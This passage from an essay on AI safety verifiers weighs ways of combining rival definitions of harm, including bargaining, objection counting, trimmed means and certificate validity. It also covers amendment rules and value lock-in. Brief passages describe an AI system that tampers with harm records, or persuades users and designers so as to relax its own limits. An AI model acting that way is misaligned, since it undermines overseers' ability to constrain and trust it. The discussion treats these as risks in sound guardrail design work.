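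The result also depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if negotiation fails. Since no real negotiation takes place, there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list doing nothing as one candidate. If a verifier uses refusal as the disagreement point and excludes every option below it, an output passes if no definition counts it as more harmful than refusing. Answer A passes this test. The test compares each output only with refusal, and each definition compares amounts of harm only on its own scale.

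In the burning house example, the test blocks turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, because that is harmful under the means definition and doing nothing is not. The test could also pass a seriously harmful output if a refusal were at least as harmful under every definition.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more favourable to bargaining. In one of their cases, Jane is evenly split between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Buying bed nets against malaria would be better under both theories, so imaginary representatives of the theories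 could agree on that.

Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), is similar. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Delegates for rival definitions of harm could vote in the same way on whether to release an output. If they voted only according to their own definitions, this would be much the same as the weighted rule on verdicts with a limit of 0.5. If they could trade votes, delegates might vote to release outputs that did little harm by their definition in return for votes against outputs that did a lot. Amounts of harm would then matter without a shared unit, but whether one output was approved would depend on which others were up for a vote.

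### Counting objections instead of adding harms

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use a different method that doesn't need a common scale. It is based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. An outcome of one plan is open to an objection if, by some theory, another plan has a better possible outcome and could also be expected to do better. For each plan, the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it and adds the results to get the plan's "non-acceptability". It then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

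In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The outcomes in which Hal waits and dies are objectionable under a utilitarian theory, and every outcome of the theft is objectionable under an absolute rule against stealing. If each objectionable outcome is counted once and weighted by its probability, waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1.00, so Hal should wait.

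In a more detailed simulation, Kolker and colleagues used one theory for Hal's welfare and another for Carla's, and the planner chose a plan in which Hal stole insulin. He still stole it when they added a rule against stealing, but the plan's non-acceptability rose from 0.109 to 0.237. With a rule that allowed stealing if Hal paid for the insulin, he left as much money as he could, and the plan's non-acceptability was 0.147.

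The method compares values only within each theory, so changing the utilitarian value of a death from −10 to −1,000 would make no difference in the first example. But it gives an objection about a theft the same weight as an objection about a death, which is why waiting came out ahead. Stakeholders can rank the theories, with ties allowed, but the method doesn't use credences. An objection from a lower-ranked theory doesn't count if the plan is better under a higher-ranked theory.

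Adding a doomsday option would not affect the choice between the other plans, because an option that is worse by every theory never gives grounds for an objection. But a plan with no alternatives has a non-acceptability of 0 however much harm it does, so the method can only rank plans against each other. If we treat each definition as a theory in the medical example, answer A starts with no objections. If a nurse then becomes available to keep the patient's welfare at 0.6, answer A gets an objection under the temporal definition, although the answer hasn't changed.

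### When one definition outweighs the rest

Even a common scale can cause problems if one definition's amounts are extremely large. Szabo and colleagues give another version of the firefighting robot's choice between two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of still containing its four residents. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a deontological theory in which leaving someone in immediate danger is a very grave wrong.

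| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the room on the right, although it is 99% confident in the theory that favours the left. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The robot's choice depends on the units, since dividing the deontological figures by 100 would reverse it. But Szabo and colleagues don't think designers can always remove such differences by normalising. International law, for example, prohibits torture whatever the consequences of refraining from it.

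A method is fanatical if it is always possible to add theories with a low total credence that determine the ranking by themselves. Expected choiceworthiness is provably fanatical, however low that credence is. If a verifier's limit on expected harm is 0.05, a definition with a credence of one in a million could block an output by assigning it more than 50,000 units of harm. If a definition assigned infinite harm, any credence above zero would be enough. Because amounts of harm are never negative, an extreme definition can't offset the harm that other definitions assign to an output, but it can block every output, including refusals.

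The simplest way to keep an unlikely definition from blocking an output alone is to cap the amount of harm under any definition, which a bounded safety specification needs anyway. If the cap is 1 and the limit on expected harm is 0.05, a definition with a credence of 0.05 or less can never block an output alone. The drawback is that all harms at or above the cap count the same. If the cap were the harm of one death, the verifier would treat an output that killed 1,000 people the same as one that killed one person.

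Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, a trimmed mean and a weighted median. The trimmed mean leaves out the theories with the highest and lowest scores for an option, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end. The weighted median takes the middle score, with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below. They prove that trimming prevents fanaticism by theories whose total credence is within the trimmed share, and that the median prevents it completely.

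Both methods give each output its own score, which a verifier can compare with a limit. In the medical example, trimming 20% at each end removes the temporal definition, so its unit no longer matters. Answer A then scores 0 and the refusal scores 0.0375 (0.03 divided by the remaining credence of 0.8), so both pass. The refusal's median is 0.05, halfway between the counterfactual amount of 0 and the causal amount of 0.1, so it barely passes under that method too.

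If one theory has a credence above 0.5, the median also depends only on that theory, however high the stakes are on the others. Szabo and colleagues therefore favour a moderate amount of trimming. But for a verifier, any trimming at the top removes the definitions under which an output is most harmful, and one of the main reasons for hedging was to take account of improbable definitions under which the harm is grave.

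### Definitions that cannot share a scale

Some definitions may be comparable with each other but not with the rest. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, suggest adding up the comparable theories first and using a voting method only between the resulting groups. A verifier could instead give each group its own limit and require an output to stay within all of them, so that nobody has to weigh harm in one group against harm in another. For example, the counterfactual, temporal and causal definitions could form a group that measures welfare, and a definition based on deception could have a separate limit. The bank chatbot's lie would then exceed the deception limit even if the customer ended up better off than with no advice.

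Separate limits still require some comparison, because the designer decides how strict to be about each kind of harm. They also bring back some over-blocking, since any single group can reject an output.

Ecoffet and Lehman also consider that a common scale may exist but be difficult to find. Researchers could ask experts for values directly, or infer the scale from what experts would do in particular cases when unsure which theory was right. For example, if experts accepted the limit of 0.05 and the other figures in the medical example, and would release answer A but not the refusal, their choices would imply that k is between 1/3 and 2.5. More cases could narrow that range. If the experts' ranges didn't overlap, the designer would have no agreed exchange rate and could use separate limits instead.

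## Which parts of the scheme must be frozen

Once a designer has chosen definitions, credences and limits, someone will eventually want to change them. Suppose a hospital relies on a certificate for answer A, and a month later the designer adds a new definition of harm. Whether the certificate still holds depends on the combination rule and on what changed. A designer can freeze any of four things and leave the others open:

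- the candidate definitions
- the credences in them
- the combination rule, including its limits, caps and exchange rates
- the amendment procedure, meaning who may add or remove definitions and what they must do first

### What a change does to existing certificates

Under the strict rule, adding a definition requires one new check for each certified output still in use. A library of 10,000 approved answers needs 10,000 new checks, but an answer the chatbot gave last week and will never give again needs none.

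Adding a definition sometimes takes more work than that. A definition based on deception needs a world model that predicts what a customer will believe, and if extending the model changes its predictions about welfare, the verifier has to repeat the old checks too. Also, if ten definitions share a joint risk limit of 0.01 equally, adding an eleventh lowers each one's share from 0.001 to about 0.0009, so a certificate that records a risk of "at most 0.001" is no longer good enough.

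Removing a definition requires no new checks, because an output that passes ten definitions passes any nine of them. Some rejected outputs will now pass, and the verifier can identify them if it recorded a result for every definition instead of stopping at the first failure. Making a definition more lenient, for example by lowering the causal account's default from 0.5 to 0.4, doesn't require new checks either. Changes in the credences matter only if the designer uses them to decide which definitions stay on the list.

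Under the weighted rule, a certificate also depends on the credences. The total variation between two sets of credences is the amount of credence that moves between definitions, which equals half the sum of the absolute changes. If an amount t moves, an output's score can rise by at most t. It rises by the full t only if all of that credence moves from definitions that count the output as harmless to definitions that count it as harmful. A certificate therefore remains valid after any shift no larger than its margin, which is the limit λ minus the score. Answer A scores 0.20 against a limit of 0.25, so its certificate remains valid after a shift of up to 0.05.

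| Change | Counterfactual | Temporal | Causal | Answer A's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | pass |
| 0.05 moves from counterfactual to temporal | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | pass |
| 0.06 moves from counterfactual to temporal | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | fail |
| 0.30 moves from counterfactual to causal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | pass |
| Designer removes the causal definition | 0.71 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | fail |

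Answer A also passes after some much larger shifts, such as the move of 0.30 between two definitions that both count it as harmless. Anyone with the list of verdicts can recalculate the score after a change, so the margin is mainly useful beforehand, when nobody knows how the credences will move. Small shifts add up, so if 0.02 moves to the temporal definition every year, answer A passes for two years and fails in the third.

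In the last row, removing a definition invalidates a certificate, which cannot happen under the strict rule. The designer removes a definition that counted answer A as harmless and rescales the other credences to add up to 1. The temporal definition then has enough credence to block the answer by itself.

When the weighted rule uses amounts of harm, the tolerated shift is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and smallest amounts. Answer A's weighted sum was 0.02 against a limit of 0.05, and its amounts ranged from 0 to 0.1, so its tolerated shift is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.30. An output that does 1,000 units of harm by one definition and none by the others could tolerate almost no shift, which is another reason to cap the amounts.

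If the scheme changes from the strict rule to the weighted rule on verdicts, all certificates stay valid, because an output that passes every definition scores 0. If it changes from the weighted rule to the strict rule, only the certificates of outputs that score 0 stay valid.

Freezing the list of definitions gives little protection if the procedure for amending it can still be changed. Someone who wants to remove a definition but lacks the votes could start by changing the voting rule, which would affect no certificate at first.

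### Unrestricted additions and removals

If anyone may add a definition under the strict rule, anyone can shut the system down by adding one that counts every output as harmful. The safe set can also become empty by accident, as it does with the two definitions in the burning house example.

As a safeguard, the designer could keep a fixed set of test situations and admit a new definition only if the enlarged list still allows at least one option in each. But this test favours whichever definition came first. The burning house case, for example, would exclude whichever of the means and abandonment definitions was proposed second. It would be fairer to treat a failed test as a reason to review both definitions.

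Under the weighted rule, adding a definition can also make the verifier more permissive, because the other definitions then receive less credence. The chatbot's refusal scores 0.5 and fails. If the designer added a definition that never counts refusals as harmful, gave it a credence of 0.5 and halved the other credences, the refusal would score 0.25 and pass. A company that found refusals cheaper than good medical advice would have a reason to propose such a definition.

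Removing a definition is more tempting for most developers than adding one. A company that loses customers to over-blocking has a reason to drop whichever definition blocks the most. The company benefits at once because the system answers more requests, but harm that only the dropped definition covers may take years to come to light, and the company may have stopped measuring it. Each removal can look reasonable by itself, and it will still be true that the output passed every definition on the list. Certificates should therefore include which list was used and when it was last changed.

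If definitions of harm are easier to add than to remove, the safe set shrinks over time, possibly to nothing. If removing them is easier, the list gets weaker. A designer could let new definitions take effect quickly but expire after a year unless reviewers confirm them, and keep established definitions in force until reviewers finish considering their removal.

### Why observations may not change the credences

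It might seem better to let evidence decide, so that bad definitions lose credence and good ones gain it. Bayes' rule shows when this can happen. For two definitions D₁ and D₂,

P(D₁ | data) / P(D₂ | data) = P(D₁) / P(D₂) × P(data | D₁) / P(data | D₂).

If both definitions predict the same data, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio of credences never changes. The temporal and causal definitions in the medical example use the same world model, so the ratio of their credences will still be 2 to 3 after a million patients.

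Bengio and colleagues prove that credence in the true theory approaches 1 as independent data accumulate. The proof assumes that no two theories predict exactly the same data. In their example, one theory defines "harm" as harm that has occurred and another as harm that someone has recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, which breaks the assumption. If the recording fails, the data can favour the wrong theory. Suppose an AI system injures someone but the record shows no injury. The data come from the record, so the theory that "harm" means recorded harm predicted them correctly, and the theory that "harm" means actual harm loses credence, perhaps dramatically.

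A cautious enough cut-off may give partial protection, because it very probably keeps both theories in the set that the guardrail checks until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harmful, the system can try to avoid tampering with it. This protection depends on keeping a theory that the data can't distinguish from its rival, so a designer shouldn't drop a definition merely because it has never made a difference.

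### What could count as moral evidence

People's judgements about cases can separate definitions that observations of patients can't distinguish, if the designer assumes how often those judgements are right. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of judging a case as the right definition does. Ten people consider the doctor who slows an incurable disease when no better treatment is available. Nine say she did not harm the patient, as the causal definition implies, and one says she did, as the temporal definition implies. These judgements multiply the ratio of credence in the causal definition to credence in the temporal definition by 1.5⁸, or about 26, raising it from 1.5 to about 38.

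This result depends mainly on the assumption. If people's judgements were right only half the time, they would not change the ratio. If all ten people were repeating the same textbook, their answers would count as roughly one judgement, and the ratio would rise only to about 2.25. An AI system that talks to millions of people could also influence the judgements that set its own limits. For example, a chatbot might persuade patients that a decline in their health was not harmful. The designer should therefore collect judgements from people whom the system has not tried to persuade, or at least check whether its users judge differently from other people.

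Arguments can also be evidence. Sepielli, in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, sees no relevant difference between moral reasoning and gathering evidence, and cites the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 demonstration that more evidence almost always has some value to the person deciding. Beckers and colleagues pointed out that if no treatment is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. This is a consequence of a definition, not a new observation, but someone who finds it absurd has a reason to lower her credence in that definition.

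A change of mood is not evidence. In one of Sepielli's examples, a doctor doubts whether a medicine is safe for a child, feels confident after a swig of coffee or a rousing song on the hospital radio, and writes the prescription. The parents should be no happier than if she had prescribed it while still in doubt. The same applies to a committee that becomes more confident in a lenient definition of harm just before a product launch. Requiring a written argument for every change in the credences would make such cases easier to spot.

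The engineering is less of an obstacle, because Ecoffet and Lehman showed that a designer can train the parts of an agent in simulation under many credences, then change the credences later without retraining it. Variance voting also requires a model that estimates how the spread of each theory's scores changes with the credences, since the credences affect what the agent does and therefore which situations it faces. But Ecoffet and Lehman took the credences from the designer or a survey, and left open how an agent could revise them from experience. Because such an agent's behavior depends on its credences, a certificate for its policy must cover every set of credences the designer might later choose.

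### Definitions nobody has thought of

All this assumes that the right definition is on the list. Designers may discover a kind of harm only after a system is in use. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the example of a robot that follows all its rules but causes psychological harm, a category its designers had not included.

A cautious designer might reserve some credence for a definition that nobody has thought of yet. The verifier can't check outputs against that definition, so the designer has to decide how the verifier should treat the reserved credence. Suppose it is 0.1, and the other credences shrink in proportion. If the verifier assumes the unknown definition counts every output as harmless, answer A's score falls from 0.20 to 0.18. If it assumes the definition counts every output as harmful, the score rises to 0.28 and the answer fails. Under the strict rule, the harmful assumption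 would make every output fail, while the harmless one would not change any result.

Neither assumption helps the verifier tell which outputs are more dangerous. The pessimistic one is still useful under the weighted rule, because an output that passes with 0.1 in reserve would still pass if any one new definition with a credence of up to 0.1 were added. Without the reserve, answer A would still pass if the new definition had a credence of up to 0.0625, provided the other credences shrank in proportion.

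The strict rule's guarantee doesn't cover the reserve. If the right definition is missing and counts as harmful an output that every candidate accepts, the verifier will pass that output. A designer with 0.1 in reserve can say only that, if the world model is sound, their credence that a passing output is harmful is at most 10%. This 10% is a guess, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that the right definition is missing.

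In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø propose that when people become aware of a new possibility, the ratios between their old probabilities should stay the same. Under this rule, if the designer adds a deception definition with a credence of 0.1, the credences in the counterfactual, temporal and causal definitions would fall from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.27. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this shouldn't be a general rule, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other.

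That could happen with definitions of harm in the bank chatbot case. Suppose a designer is evenly split between two definitions, one that uses silence as the baseline and one that uses a truthful answer, and she supports the second only because it condemns the lie. Once she thinks of a definition based on deception, which condemns the lie more directly, she has less reason to support the truthful baseline. Most of the new definition's credence should come from that baseline, so the ratio between the two old definitions should change. A rule that automatically shrank every credence in proportion would wrongly keep that ratio the same.

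Collecting more judgements doesn't solve the problem. If the true theory is missing, Bengio and colleagues note, credence concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories may not be the safest. Suppose that, over 100 cases, D₁ agrees with people's judgements 95 times and D₂ agrees 90 times. If the designer assumes that judgements match the right definition 90% of the time, the data favour D₁ by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. If D₁'s five errors were all serious harms it missed and D₂'s ten were all false alarms, the designer would be almost certain of the more dangerous definition.

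### A claimed proof that no specification is complete

Young claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. If he is right, freezing any list of definitions would make some errors permanent.

The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone would be, without further information, about the true classification O of states as harmful or harmless. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification I removes. According to Young's theorem, if the truth about harm is external to the specification, then I(O; I) is always less than H(O).

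The proof is only a sketch, and its first step assumes what the theorem is meant to prove. The two steps are that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external to it, and that a perfect specification would lack nothing. The first doesn't follow from O being external, since a phone book is external to its photocopy, which can still contain every number. Standard information theory shows only that I(O; I) can't be greater than H(O). The theorem is also false as stated when every state in the domain is harmless, because H(O) is then 0 and mutual information can't be negative.

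Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. A specification that labelled every harmful state harmless and every harmless state harmful would have a perfect ratio of 1, because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the correct labels. A specification that forbade everything would have a ratio of 0, although it would let no harmful output through. The strict rule only has to forbid every harmful output and need not match the true classification exactly, so even a valid proof of Young's theorem would not show that a safe list was impossible.

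Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases. But if they disagree because they use different definitions, each definition could still be complete by its own standard. He calls his later claims conjectures and acknowledges that others could challenge his assumptions about formal systems.

He argues, more modestly, that a critic needs a standard of harm outside a definition to show that the definition misses some harm, and a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't really harmful. Checking a list of definitions against itself therefore can't establish that the list is complete. This is a good reason to keep a way of adding definitions, though it doesn't show that every list must be incomplete.

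### Doubt about the combination rule

A designer may also be unsure whether to use the strict rule or the weighted rule. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the weighted rule, which passes answer A, and 0.4 in the strict rule, which rejects it. If she follows the rule she finds more credible, the answer passes. If she applies a weighted rule to the two rules, again with a limit of 0.25, the answer fails because 0.4 exceeds the limit. She then has to choose between these two methods, and she could be unsure about that too.

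Sepielli calls this the guidance regress problem. He observes that people do manage to stop, because they need a rule only for doubts they are conscious of, and those run out after a level or two. But he thinks this solves only the psychological problem of how people can act. It doesn't make the action less risky, as the example of the doctor with the coffee shows.

He still thinks going up a level is worthwhile, because someone who considers several rules and then acts on just one gives no weight to others that she thinks might be right. He also points out that people at the end of the regress aren't choosing at random. The doctor may not know whether to prescribe the medicine, but she knows not to give the child turpentine. Similarly, a designer knows that any output that scores 0 passes under both rules and any output that scores above λ fails under both, so her doubt matters only for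 outputs in between.

Another answer is that the regress may converge. Suppose the designer has 0.5 credence that an output does one unit of harm and 0.5 credence that it does none. An averaging rule gives the output a score of 0.5. A more cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, gives it 0.75. If she is evenly split between these rules, she can apply each of them to the two scores, which gives 0.625 and 0.688. Applying them again gives 0.656 and 0.672. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time and both scores approach 2/3, so she doesn't have to decide which rule is right.

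This provably works for any finite set of rules under certain conditions. The scores must share a scale. Every rule must give a score in every case, and that score must not jump when the rule's inputs change slightly. The designer must have the same credences in the rules at every level and, whenever the scores differ, must accept that the right score is between the lowest and the highest.

The strict rule doesn't meet the last condition, because it always takes the worst verdict. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.01 in the strict rule and 0.99 in averaging, and only one definition, with a credence of 0.01, counts an output as harmful. The output scores 0.01 under averaging and 1 under the strict rule. At the next level, the average of those two scores, weighted by her credence in each rule, is 0.0199. After 100 levels it is about 0.63, and it keeps rising towards 1, which is the strict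 rule's answer. The same happens with any nonzero credence in the strict rule, however small. If she also gives some credence to a rule that always takes the best case, the range of scores never narrows.

A third way to stop the regress is to treat one rule for handling doubt as correct whatever anyone believes about it, which applies externalism one level up. None of these answers establishes which rule a designer should write into the verifier. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, shows that designers face a similar regress when they try to avoid arbitrary choices while people disagree about moral decisions. She argues that the existing strategies stop at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. A verifier has to use some combination rule at any given time, so its designer will have to choose one without proof that it is right. This is a reason to record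 the choice and allow it to be revised.

### Freezing and value lock-in

Freezing the list, the credences and the rule keeps the meaning of a certificate the same from year to year, so a hospital can compare two systems certified at different times. It also stops a developer under commercial pressure from quietly removing a definition, and a government from ordering the removal of one that protects its critics. An AI system that has learned to influence its designers can't get them to relax its limits.

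The main objection to freezing the definitions is that they may be wrong. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. He argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a society that had made its values permanent before abolition might have kept slavery indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make such lock-in technically possible. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values, and AI systems could keep applying it to new cases for millions of years or longer.

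Freezing the list matters more when the verifier covers more AI systems. If one company freezes a list for one chatbot, its users can switch to another. If every powerful AI system had to run behind a single gatekeeper, as originally hoped in Dalrymple's programme, a frozen list would settle what counts as harm for everyone. A missing definition would then leave people unprotected from that harm indefinitely, and a mistaken one could block useful outputs just as long. Under the strict rule, later designers couldn't fix the mistaken definition by adding others, because additions never make more outputs pass.

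The middle course is to fix only the amendment procedure. MacAskill notes that, paradoxically, people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Constitutions work similarly. Germany's Basic Law allows amendments by a two-thirds majority in both legislative chambers, but forbids any that would affect a few principles, including human dignity.

A verifier's list of definitions and its rule could stay unchanged between scheduled reviews, so that certificates have a known lifetime. If the credences could shift by at most 0.02 a year in total variation, those shifts could not invalidate answer A's certificate for two years. Anyone proposing a new definition would have to show how many sample outputs it would block and whether it would leave any test situation without a permitted option. Anyone proposing to remove a definition would have to publish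 their reasons and give the people it protects time to object. Urgent additions could take effect at once and lapse unless the next review confirmed them.

Freezing the procedure for changing the list still leaves some lock-in. If only developers can vote, the list will keep reflecting what developers think harm is, however often they revise it. The designer also has to choose the procedure under the same kind of doubt as the combination rule. The procedure should therefore be amendable too, but changing it should require a larger majority and a longer delay than changing the list, so that nobody can loosen the rules and remove a definition in the same week.
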